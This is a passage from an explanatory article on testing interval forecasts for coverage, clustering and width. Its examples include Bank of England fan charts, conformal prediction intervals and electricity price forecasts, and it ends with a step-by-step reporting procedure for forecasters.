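| T_00, T_01, T_10, T_11 | 11, 3, 3, 4 | 10, 5, 6, 4 |
| Exact p-value for the number outside | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| LR_ind | 2.62 | 0.12 |
| Adjacent pairs expected by chance | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Permutation p-value for clustering | 0.054 | 0.48 |

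Wallis compares the frequencies without giving p-values and concludes that the year-ahead bands were too wide. The count alone does not establish this, since its p-value is 0.13, or 0.085 with the chi-squared version of LR_uc. The sizes of the errors are more informative, because their standard deviation was 0.42 percentage points, while the Bank's forecasts had assumed between 0.48 and 0.79. An earlier article by Wallis, *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, calculated exact p-values using data to mid-2001.

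The year-ahead exceedances also seem to cluster. Wallis treats these forecasts as five steps ahead, so successive errors share several quarters of shocks and can cluster even when the forecasts are sound. The current-quarter forecasts don't have this overlap, and their four adjacent pairs are close to the 3.5 expected by chance.

All four year-ahead outcomes below the band came from forecasts made between August 1998 and February 2000, and all three above it came from forecasts made in 2002. Neither the total number of misses nor the near-equal split between the two sides shows this pattern. Wallis links the early errors to the unexpectedly persistent strength of sterling and the later ones to surprisingly high house price inflation. Over the whole period, the average error was almost exactly zero.

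Even a short record can reveal a large fault. Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research made seven comparable year-ahead forecasts, and all seven outcomes fell inside the central 50% band. If the forecasts were correct, the probability of this would be 1/128, or 0.8%. The institute had assumed a standard deviation of at least 1.67 points for six of the seven forecasts, but the errors had a standard deviation of 0.37.

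In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the Bank's fan charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation, but less so for GDP growth.

### Forty quarterly forecasts

Ten years of quarterly forecasts with 90% intervals should produce, on average, four exceedances and about 0.4 pairs of consecutive exceedances. At the 5% level, the coverage test rejects only if there are no exceedances or at least nine, whether the p-value is exact or from the chi-squared distribution. It therefore rejects correct forecasts 3.0% of the time.

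If the intervals cover only 80% of outcomes, the test detects this 41% of the time. If they cover 70%, it detects this 89% of the time. The test also rejects intervals that cover 98% in about 45% of records, nearly always because there are no exceedances. With forty quarters of data, a forecaster can therefore detect large errors in coverage but not small ones.

The record is less informative about clustering. About 30% of records from correct forecasts contain at least one pair of adjacent exceedances. With exactly four exceedances, the chance is 28%, so a single pair is not evidence of clustering. Two adjacent pairs, either three exceedances in a row and one elsewhere or two separate pairs, would be evidence, since random placement produces at least two pairs only 2.2% of the time.

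The split between the sides is just as hard to test. Four exceedances on the same side give a p-value of 0.125, and five give 0.063. It takes six on the same side to reject at the 5% level.

A forecaster with a full distribution can improve the check by also testing the 50% interval, which should have 20 exceedances and nearly ten adjacent pairs of exceedances. This tests a different claim, because a forecast can be right about the middle of the distribution and wrong about the tails. The examiner should therefore choose the main coverage level before seeing the outcomes. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2013), in *Testing Interval Forecasts*, offer another test with separate coverage, independence and joint parts. It performed well in their simulations with realistic sample sizes, and it also works for asymmetric intervals.

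### Conformal intervals and machine learning

Many machine-learning forecasters now use conformal prediction, which turns a point forecast into an interval using past forecast errors. In the simplest version, the forecaster sets aside n past cases as a calibration set and ranks their absolute errors. For a 90% interval with n = 200, the half-width is the 181st smallest error. If past and future errors are exchangeable, a new outcome falls inside the interval with probability at least 90%.

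This guarantee covers only the total, because taking absolute values discards the sign of each error. If the largest errors are mostly upward price spikes, most exceedances will be above the interval. The guarantee is also an average over all dates, so exceedances can still cluster, as with any interval of constant width. In practice, though, conformal intervals for intraday electricity prices frequently pass Christoffersen's test, according to the review *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2025). Results at one nominal coverage may not carry over to another. In *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023), conformal intervals for German prices passed Kupiec's test at the 5% significance level in 19 of 24 hours when the nominal coverage was 50%, but in none when it was 70% or 90%.

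Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, ask what to conclude when 90% intervals cover only 85% of outcomes. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage over m test outcomes is approximately

√[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)].

The 1/n term accounts for the uncertainty in the half-width, which is itself an estimate. If n and m are both 200, the observed coverage is 1.67 standard errors too low, which gives a p-value of 0.096. Kupiec's test ignores the uncertainty from calibration and gives 0.027 for the same 30 exceedances. Dependence between the errors usually increases the standard error further. Zhai and colleagues estimate the standard error from blocks of consecutive calibration cases and compare the resulting statistic with a normal distribution, so their p-values are asymptotic. The normal limit can fail when errors have very long memory,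 so in that case they estimate the distribution from historical blocks instead.

Their test treats dependence between exceedances as a source of uncertainty about coverage, whereas Christoffersen's LR_ind treats it as a fault in the forecasts. Clustering widens the margin of error in their test, so an interval with clustered exceedances could pass that test because of the clustering but fail LR_ind.

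In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared 90% intervals for hourly British day-ahead prices over a full year. A standard statistical benchmark covered 89.3% of all hours, closer to 90% than any other model, but only 6% of the hours when the price rose above £200 per megawatt-hour. A neural network covered 12% of those high-price hours. Conformal recalibration restored the network's overall coverage to 90% but raised its high-price coverage only to 19%. Combining the network with two other models raised high-price coverage to 65% without widening the intervals.

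These coverage rates come without p-values, and the rates for high prices need careful interpretation. Even an ideal 90% interval will miss more than 10% of the hours that turn out to have extreme prices, because those hours are selected by their outcomes. Agrawal and O'Sullivan warn that judging forecasts only on such hours can reward uninformative forecasts. A fair test would select hours by something known beforehand, such as a forecast shortage of generating capacity. The case for the combined forecast is stronger because its average score over all hours also improved.

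### Forecasts with no natural order

Suppose someone gives 80% intervals for twenty unrelated quantities, such as the length of a river, the population of a city and the weight of an aircraft, and four of the true values fall outside their intervals. The coverage test works as usual if the errors are independent, but the independence test depends on the order of the forecasts, and these have no natural order. The same results could match the scattered row of twenty shown at the beginning, with an LR_ind of 2.16, if listed in one order, or the clustered row, with an LR_ind of 7.71, if listed in another.

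Sorting the questions at random keeps the statistic from misleading but also makes it uninformative. If they are sorted by topic instead, the statistic responds to differences between topics, much as *Volatility in Prediction Markets* found when pooling contracts. An examiner interested in those differences should test them directly by comparing exceedance rates across topics, and get a p-value by shuffling the exceedances among all the questions.

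Dates alone don't always give a usable order. If a forecaster answers fifty questions on the same day and they resolve over the following year, LR_ind can't measure the forecaster's skill, for the same reason as with overlapping forecasts. Questions that depend on the same event, such as an election, are a problem for the coverage test too, because their exceedances are not independent.

### Why width matters

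A forecaster can reach the right coverage by mixing intervals that are too narrow with ones that are too wide. Suppose outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, and each day the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to issue an 81% or a 99% interval, labeling both as 90%. Exceedances are independent, occur 10% of the time, and are equally likely on either side. No test based only on the exceedance record can distinguish this forecaster from one who issues correct 90% intervals, even though the mixed intervals are 18% wider on average.

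Taylor gives an extreme version, a two-sided form of the random VaR described earlier, which passes even the two-sided version of Christoffersen's test.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, penalizes both excess width and misses. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/p)(l − y) if y is below l,
S = (u − l) if y is inside,
S = (u − l) + (2/p)(y − u) if y is above u.

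Lower scores are better. For the 95% temperature interval of 14 to 21 °C, a high of 23 °C gives a score of 7 + 40 × 2 = 87, while an interval of 12 to 24 °C would have scored 12.

Raising the upper bound slightly widens the interval by that amount, but reduces the penalty by 2/p times as much when the outcome is above the bound. The two effects balance when the probability of an outcome above the bound is p/2, and the same holds for outcomes below the lower bound. The correct central interval therefore has the best expected score. In the coin-toss example, the honest forecaster's expected score is 4.13 and the other's is 4.81.

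Allen and colleagues split the average score into the score of the best constant interval, minus the gain from information in the forecasts, plus the loss from miscalibrated bounds. For the coin-tosser, these are 4.13, 0 and 0.68. The coin tosses contain no information, so the excess over the best constant interval's score is all due to miscalibration. They estimate the parts with a form of regression in which higher bounds must go with higher outcomes. A simpler check is to compare the exceedance rates of the narrow and wide halves of the record, which here would be 19% and 1%.

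Coverage and quality also differ in real forecasts. Weron and Maciejowska used Kupiec's test to check 95% intervals for Spanish day-ahead prices from 2022 to 2024. Historical simulation passed for all 24 hours of the day, while one regression method that averages several forecasts passed for only 13. But historical simulation had the worst average score of the seven methods over the whole price distribution, 12.93 compared with 12.05 for the regression method. Weron and Maciejowska expected about 55 exceedances for each hour of the day under correct coverage, so using simulated instead of chi-squared p-values would hardly affect this result.

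### A procedure for forecasters

1. Before the outcome is known, record when the forecast was made, the date it is for, both bounds, and the probability promised on each side. Afterwards, add the outcome and the time it became known.
2. Print the number of forecasts, the exceedances below and above, and the number expected on each side. If the forecasts have a natural order and each outcome was known before the next forecast, print T_00, T_01, T_10 and T_11 as well.
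3. Compute an exact p-value for the total number of exceedances and another for the split between the sides.
4. For ordered forecasts, compute a permutation p-value for LR_ind and a Monte Carlo p-value for LR_cc. Decide in advance which test is the main one, or divide the significance level among them. If the horizons overlap, test interleaved subsequences instead.
5. Report the average width and interval score next to those of a simple benchmark, such as an interval based on past forecast errors. Compare coverage for the wide and narrow halves of the record.
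6. If no test rejects, give the counts and the range of exceedance rates that the data allow, rather than calling the forecasts "well calibrated" or "validated".

For the Bank of England's current-quarter forecasts, a suitable statement would be: "Ten of 26 outcomes fell outside the 50% band, five on each side, compared with 13 expected (exact p-value 0.33). In four pairs of consecutive outcomes, both fell outside the band, compared with 3.5 pairs expected by chance. If outcomes fall outside the band independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 20% to 59%, so the bands could still be much too wide or somewhat too narrow."
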